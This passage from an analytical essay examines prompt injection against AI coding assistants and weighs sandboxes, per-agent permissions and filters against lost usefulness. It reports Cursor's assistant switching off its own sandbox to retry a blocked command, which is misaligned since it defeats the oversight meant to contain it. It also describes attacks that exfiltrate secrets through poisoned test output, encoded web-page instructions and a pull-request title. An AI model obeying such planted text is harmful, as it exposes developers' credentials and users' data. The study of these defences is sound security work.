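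Coding also differs from office work in that data can become instructions. An email address remains data after CaMeL uses it, but a fix written by the quarantined model becomes a program when the assistant runs the tests, and it runs with whatever access the test command has. So although CaMeL can control who receives the fix, the test command still needs a sandbox.

### Fixing the permissions instead of the steps

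Some newer designs fix only the upper limit on what the assistant can do, and let it read errors and change its plan within that limit. The clearest test on coding is in *Authority Is Not a String*, for which Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) built a system called CapScope on Pi, an open-source coding agent.

Before the assistant opens any file, a model receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files and folders. It uses these to predict which folders the assistant will need to read or change and which commands it will need to run. Ordinary code checks the prediction and sets it as the maximum access allowed for the whole task. The harness stores the permissions where the model can't edit them.

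CapScope then divides the work between agents with different permissions. An orchestrator plans the repair and delegates it. A runner runs the tests, a patcher edits the code, and a verifier runs the tests again. The harness checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it. It also splits compound commands into their parts, so permission to run the test program pytest doesn't cover a second command chained to it.

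Bouras and colleagues explain the benefit with a poisoned test. When the runner executes it, the test prints an official-looking note saying that a signing key has changed and that the assistant should put the new one in src/auth/keys.py. The attacker knows the new key and could use it to forge logins. A rule against dangerous commands wouldn't block this edit, because it is an ordinary change to a source file. A single set of permissions for the task couldn't prevent it either, because the repair requires editing source files. Under CapScope, the runner reads the note but has no permission to edit anything.

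They tested five small Python repairs. In each run they planted an instruction in one of five places: the README, the AGENTS.md file of instructions for assistants, a skill file (a reusable prompt stored in the project), a code comment, or the test output. The instruction was to do something plausible but unnecessary that left a detectable trace. They ran each combination three times under each of four sets of permissions.

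| Permissions | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because the planted requests looked like normal development work. Giving each agent its own permissions had by far the largest effect, and it reduced completed repairs no more than the shared policy did. The model still tried to carry out the planted instruction in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, but the harness let it do so in only three.

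Of the seven repairs that CapScope failed to complete, only two failed because the initial prediction had left out a permission the patcher needed. Asking the user for that permission might have saved them, but Bouras and colleagues had switched that option off. In another two, the runner worked out the right edit but the job never reached the patcher. The last three ended with passing tests but ran out of time.

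The delay is a more serious drawback. CapScope more than doubled the average time, although five runs that reached the 15-minute limit raised that average. The median was 208 seconds. Part of the delay came from the model retrying a forbidden action after each refusal. A person could have ended the retries by rejecting the first attempt.

All three successful attacks used AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways an attack can get through. An agent may receive broader permissions than its job requires, such as access to a whole folder instead of one file. Or the planted text may influence how the orchestrator describes a job, so that the harness gives the next agent the permission the attacker wants. In CapScope, unlike CaMeL, untrusted text can therefore still affect what the assistant decides to do, as long as the action is below the ceiling.

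An attacker who knew this would concentrate on the orchestrator, but the test didn't include such adaptive attacks. It also used only one model, Qwen3.5-flash, on five bugs. These were much simpler than a large redesign or a change of dependencies, where permissions would be harder to predict from file names. The drop from 33 attacks to three is too large to be chance, but it gives little idea of how often a determined attacker would succeed against a commercial assistant.

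CapScope also isn't designed to keep data confidential. An agent that may read one file and write another can copy data between them, and search commands can read files outside the permitted folders. An allowed test command runs the project's own code, so a hostile test could do damage without manipulating the model. Bouras and colleagues therefore say that CapScope still needs a sandbox, and suggest combining it with data-flow tracking.

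*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a programming language's own checks to set similar limits. The model writes the code for each action only when the program reaches that point, so it can respond to what it has learned. A compiler then checks all of this code before any of it runs, and rejects it if it uses a tool or resource that the surrounding program hasn't made available. LACUNA completed 76.0% of 392 customer-service-style tasks, about as many as an ordinary agent. Zhao and colleagues didn't test it on repairing software, and they accept that hostile text may influence what the model does within the limits.

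### Simple data-flow rules in products

A product can apply a data-flow rule without adopting a whole system like CaMeL. The restriction on Claude's web-fetch tool was such a rule, because it depended only on where an address came from. Ayush Paul's attack relied on an exception for links on fetched pages, and Anthropic has since removed that exception.

A coding assistant could use similar rules for its riskiest actions. It might upload code only to a repository the developer named, or install only packages already in the project's list before the task began. Ordinary code can check both rules, and the assistant could still read any error message or bug report while working on a fix. But the developer would have to approve any new package, even when the fix needed one.

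## What does restriction cost, and who should decide?

An assistant that may install only packages on an approved list can't finish a fix that needs an unlisted one until the developer steps in. Every access limit has drawbacks like this, and critics think that together they remove most of the tool's value. Private data, text from strangers and an outside connection together make data theft possible, but developers rely on all three when they have an assistant work on private code, look things up, and download or publish what the job requires.

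### Ordinary tasks that need risky access

Developers commonly ask assistants to set up unfamiliar projects, which requires reading a stranger's instructions, downloading packages and running commands. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes an attack that Mozilla's security researchers built to exploit this routine. The project's README contains normal setup steps, but a Python package is designed to fail on first use and tell the user to run an initialisation command. That command looks up an internet record the attacker controls and runs whatever it contains, which gives the attacker a remote connection with the developer's privileges.

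The project itself contains no malicious code, and the assistant only follows the guide and recovers from an error. Legitimate projects require much the same steps, except that the attacker stored the last command in an unusual place. A rule that forbade all these steps would also stop the assistant from setting up most projects.

Other tasks need secrets. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* points out that an assistant can't run a database migration, which changes how a database is organised, without a credential for that database. Debugging a live service may require its logs and an account with the cloud provider. The developer can often give the assistant something narrower, at a price:

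| Task | Access it needs | Narrower substitute | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a package | Network, strangers' code | Packages downloaded beforehand | A new package has to wait for a person |
| Read current documentation | Network, strangers' text | Saved copies or approved sites | Recent or obscure pages |
| Migrate a live database | A password that can change it | A rehearsal on a copy | A person has to run the real migration |
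| Debug a live service | Logs, cloud credentials | Read-only logs without customer details | Faults that depend on the missing details, and the ability to try a fix |

The usefulness objection shows that assistants need some of each kind of access, but not that they need all of the developer's access or every kind in the same session. A migration needs one database password, but an assistant on a typical laptop can also read the keys to every other system. Heaton (2026) writes in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* that the agent has no account of its own and "runs as you". A developer could install packages in a session without secrets, then run the migration in a separate session that reads no text from strangers.

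Some restrictions barely inconvenience programmers. In August 2025, GitHub fixed a leak of private code from Copilot Chat by disabling image display there altogether, according to BeyondMachines' *CamoLeak*. Few programmers need pictures in a chat about code. Losing network access in the middle of a difficult repair is much more disruptive.

### Measured gains and losses

Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project) than those who don't. Anthropic didn't assign anyone to a mode, and developers who already produce a lot may be more likely to choose auto mode. For example, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who says he usually has three or four sessions open at once. He would probably ship more than average in any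 mode. Pull requests also vary greatly in size and value.

Vorwerck, who writes for Anthropic, adds that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. That figure reflects the effect of auto mode more directly, but it measures how long the assistant runs, not how much useful work it finishes.

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. At the time, Claude Code required approval for most commands. Auto mode has since removed many of those prompts too, so turning on the sandbox probably saves developers less time now than it did then.

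The 25% and 84% figures both concern interruptions, and neither measures what developers gain by giving an assistant more access. Sandboxes and classifiers can both reduce approval prompts, so the pull request figure is a better argument against requiring approval for every step than against limiting access.

In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex at work, 7.2% of actions needed an exception to the sandbox's limits. This small share of actions could affect a large share of tasks. If each action had an independent 7.2% chance of needing an exception, a task with 20 actions would need at least one with probability

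1 − 0.928^20 ≈ 78%

Exceptions probably cluster in certain tasks, such as those with many downloads, so the real share should be lower. Still, a sandbox that never allowed exceptions would interfere with far more than 7% of the work, although an assistant can sometimes find another way to do a task when the sandbox blocks an action.

Tests of research designs measure lost work more directly. CapScope's permissions prevented few repairs but more than doubled the average time, while CaMeL reduced the completion of office tasks by anywhere from seven percentage points to more than half. How much a restriction hinders work therefore depends heavily on how well it fits the task, so one figure won't apply to every kind of restriction.

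### Limits that people switch off

Access limits don't protect users who turn them off, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions used to start with permission checks disabled. Defenders of filters therefore argue that a weaker defence people tolerate may prevent more harm than a stronger one they reject.

The share of attacks a defence stops across all users is the share it stops when on, multiplied by the share of users who leave it on. In a hypothetical case, a sandbox that stops 95% of attacks but is left on by only 40% of users would stop 38% overall. A classifier that stops 80% and is left on by 95% of users would stop 76%. The sandbox would do better only if more than 80% of users left it on.

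This calculation is a good reason for vendors to care about convenience, but it treats k as fixed, when vendors can influence k through their defaults. Codex runs in a sandbox unless the user turns it off, whereas Claude Code users have to turn the sandbox on. Employers can also often enforce a setting for all their developers. The calculation also assumes that developers choose one defence, when they could use both, and that b stays the same after attackers have studied the classifier.

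Gal Weizman of Forever Security investigated the browsers built into five coding tools and found ways for a web page or local file to reach the rest of the computer. In Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), he says that refusing to trust a project makes an assistant unusable, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Because people must choose between a working tool with the project's settings and a useless one without them, their choice is poor evidence that they would reject a sandbox in which the project still worked.

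Sometimes the assistant removes the limit itself. In Forever's attack on Cursor, a web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button, and the developer approved it by pressing Enter. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, but the assistant switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October. But a sandbox that the assistant can turn off is little better than a prompt rule, because it works only while the assistant leaves it on.

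### The Copilot CLI case

In October 2026, a dispute over GitHub's terminal assistant, Copilot CLI, raised the question of who is responsible when a user has accepted looser settings. Adversa AI had put the assistant in autopilot mode, where it doesn't stop to ask for approval, and told it to read a web page. The page contained scrambled instructions and the means to unscramble them. Heaton, a technology consultant, recounts that the assistant decoded the instructions and treated them as its own plan. Twenty-eight seconds later, the contents of a production secrets file arrived on Adversa's server.

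The scrambling was meant to keep safety filters from reading the instructions, a practical version of the encoding tricks in the impossibility proofs. One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, while two others refused. When model selection is set to "Auto", Copilot chooses the model, and Adversa says the user isn't told which one is running.

GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability. According to Heaton's summary, the company told The Register that the user had chosen to point the assistant at untrusted content. Heaton takes this to mean that customers are responsible for what the assistant reads and what it can access while reading.

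GitHub has a point. Adversa's user had turned on autopilot and left production secrets where the assistant could reach them, and an ordinary software patch can't make a model immune to hostile text. A developer who wants an assistant to act without supervision on any page has accepted some risk.

But the user can't judge a page before the assistant opens it, and reading web pages is a normal part of programming. The user in Auto mode also didn't choose the model, which affected whether the attack worked. GitHub could have addressed this without removing any feature, for instance by sending autopilot sessions only to the models that refused. It would be fairer to hold users responsible only for choices they knew they were making.

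### Who answers for a default?

Vendors do accept responsibility in some similar cases. *RoguePilot* was an attack on Codespaces, GitHub's online coding environments. When a developer opened one from a public bug report, Copilot automatically received the report as a prompt, including any hidden instructions. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) reports that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, patched the flaw. In June 2026 Microsoft also fixed an "insecure default" in Copilot and its editor VS Code that could disclose information over a network. According to STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2026), Microsoft assigned this flaw an official vulnerability number, although an attack needed some action by the user.

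Microsoft took the opposite view when the security company Tenable reported that a file's name could carry a prompt injection into Copilot Chat. Microsoft replied in October 2025 that this wasn't a vulnerability, because it fitted the intended design of workspace trust, according to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*. Microsoft and Anthropic gave a similar reason for declining Forever's reports on built-in browsers, and Anthropic did the same with GhostApproval.

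Vendors seem more willing to act when hostile text reaches the model without the user doing anything unusual. The distinction makes sense in principle but is hard to apply, since opening a Codespace is also something the user does. Anthropic's decisions may have been inconsistent. It declined a report Forever filed on 23 July but accepted one Noma Security filed the next day, and Help Net Security implies that both concerned the same problem.

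A dispute in November 2026 involved no attacker. When Claude Code asks to run a command and the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file inside the project folder. The file is supposed to stay on the developer's computer, and Claude Code tells git to ignore it, but that instruction doesn't carry over if somebody copies the project to another machine. It also has no effect if git was already tracking the file.

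Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro examined 104,185 public copies of the file and found secrets in 1,122 (1.1%). In 539 of the 1,105 affected projects Apiiro traced, a change that named Claude as co-author had modified the file. Another company, GitGuardian, counted 31,088 different credentials uploaded this way since January 2025, of which 5,343 still worked when it detected them.

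Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, argued that people must have created and uploaded the exposed files by hand, because the program excludes the ones it creates. GitGuardian replied that in about 3,000 cases it checked, every secret was in a rule formatted exactly like those the permission prompt writes. Cherny also said Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the leaks.

GitGuardian's evidence suggests that users aren't entirely to blame. They chose not to be asked the same question again, and few would have guessed that this also stored a password. Anthropic could remove recognisable secrets before saving a command, whereas each developer would have to know about the file where commands are saved and inspect it. Neither Anthropic nor developers can rely on scanners alone, since two popular ones missed 215 of Apiiro's 1,122 files.

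Monthly leaks fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October. GitGuardian doesn't know why, but a change in the tools is more likely than thousands of developers becoming careful at once. If so, one vendor's change prevented more leaks than a lot of advice to users would have.

GitHub itself has argued that tools that let developers create more software should also do more to protect it (Havens, 2026, *Secret protection must scale with software*). Havens was writing about leaked secrets, not the Copilot CLI case, but the principle applies to both.

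A vendor can't make every decision about access, because it doesn't know which database holds customer records or which unfamiliar website a project depends on. Blocking every doubtful case by default would also push some customers towards a less restrictive competitor. Vendors are better placed to set the default limits and explain what each option permits, while customers have to decide which data and credentials the assistant can access.

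### What official bodies advise

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; CISA, 2026). They recommend that organisations never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

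The agencies illustrate the danger with an invented company that gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction". An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, expanding access in stages, and forbidding agents from changing their own privileges. Cursor's assistant would have broken the last rule when it turned off its sandbox.

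The agencies also recommend filters. They want organisations to screen inputs for prompt injection and have a second agent check new tasks before they run. They say strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many risks, but that strict adherence to least privilege is critical. Their advice therefore favours using both, with more emphasis on limiting access.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave more specific interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the centre told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. It recommended blocking network connections by default where possible, using short-lived credentials, naming a person responsible for each agent's operation, and being able to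 stop an agent immediately. The technology news site DIGIT reports that for the riskiest work the centre prefers a disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded beforehand.

This advice supports the case for removing access. But software companies' private code is sensitive, so a literal rule against sensitive tasks would exclude much of the work they buy coding assistants to do. The centre seems to have recognised this trade-off in its earlier guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the centre advised organisations to start small and expected the clearest benefits where tasks are repetitive, well understood and low risk. Fixing an unfamiliar bug in a payment system would therefore fall outside the work where the centre expected AI to help most clearly.

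### A hobbyist with a disposable project

A hobbyist building a small game may have no code worth stealing and nothing that can't be downloaded again. If the assistant works in a disposable virtual machine, leaving the network on adds little risk and preserves nearly all of the tool's usefulness. Most of any loss would fall on the hobbyist, so there is little reason for anyone else to decide.

Work on a disposable project can still put the computer at risk. Cybernews reports that most of the projects in which Apiiro found leaked secrets belonged to individual developers. The most common secrets were service tokens, database passwords and keys for AI models, some of which an attacker could use to run up bills. A hobbyist who works outside a virtual machine therefore needs more protection than the value of the project suggests.

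Publishing the project can also shift the risk to other people. Heaton describes a worm that infected more than 400 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and stole cloud keys from developers' machines. It also planted hooks that could run it again when someone started an AI coding session. Once other programs depend on a hobbyist's package, the hobbyist is making security decisions for their users as well.

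### A company with customer data

At a company, the developer gets most of the convenience of looser limits, but customers may suffer if the assistant leaks their records. One organisation in Apiiro's study had exposed the database owner's password for a medical records application. The patients had no say in which approval prompts a developer turned off. The company should therefore set the outer limits centrally and let developers choose how they work within them.

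It also has legal reasons to do so. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments* that agents may handle regulated data without logging or approval, which makes it harder to comply with privacy laws such as the GDPR.

Some companies already combine central limits with auto mode. At the payroll company Gusto, a proxy restricts what agents can do with connected tools before auto mode evaluates any action. One of its engineers, Chad Kunsman, goes back to checking each tool call by hand when he works on production systems. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. Anthropic selected these customers for its own publicity, so they don't show how typical the practice is.

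Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has given Claude Code to all 550 employees and connected it to its main business systems. It relies on standard workflows and monitoring, and one manager has also told the classifier not to approve messages to other people. The assistant's access seems wider than the official guidance allows, though that depends on which records employees can open. A company like this could keep the assistant for everyone but withhold customer records from sessions that read outside text. That would hinder tasks that need both, such as using a public forum to investigate a customer's complaint.

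### An assistant that answers public issues

Some projects run an assistant automatically whenever somebody files a bug report or proposes a change. A stranger can then start a session as well as supply the text, and no developer is present to notice anything odd. Because no human approves each action, the usual comparison between a classifier and a tired human reviewer doesn't apply.

Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes attacks on three AI coding assistants. In one, the researcher Aonan Guan put commands in the title of a proposed code change. Anthropic's automatic security reviewer followed them and posted its own access keys in a public comment. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity. A network firewall alone could have prevented this theft only by stopping the reviewer from posting comments, since the comment contained the stolen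 keys.

GitHub protected its Copilot agent in three ways. It removed secrets from the shell's environment, scanned output for anything that looked like a secret, and put the agent behind a firewall. Guan read the secrets from another process that still held them, encoded them so that the scanner missed them, and got the agent to upload them to GitHub, which the firewall allowed. GitHub first called this a "previously identified architectural limitation", then reopened the report and paid a reward.

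Such attacks also happen outside research. Head Topics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査* summarises a study in which researchers at Radware and the Technion found 2,281 issues, proposed changes and comments on GitHub that contained hidden text for AI agents. Only 43 were malicious attacks on other people's agents, and 44% of those tried to steal credentials. When the researchers replayed the 43 attacks on five models, four never followed the hidden instructions. The fifth, the small and fast gpt-5.6-luna, followed them in eight of the attacks.

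Four models had no failures, which is a good result, but 43 attempts are too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent, and an automatic assistant lets attackers try as many times as they like. Small models are attractive for this work because they can process many reports cheaply. Deleting all hidden text would be a simple filter, but it would also delete the notes that teams leave for their own agents, which made up 67% of the cases.

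Removing secrets interferes unusually little with the work here. An assistant that sorts bug reports needs the report and perhaps the public code, and ordinary software outside its session can hold the token needed to post the answer. If the assistant can only output a label from a fixed list, a planted instruction can do little worse than mislabel a report. An assistant that also writes fixes needs more freedom, but it can work on a copy of the project and let a person publish the changes. The maintainers have to insist on these limits because the strangers who start the sessions won't do it for them.
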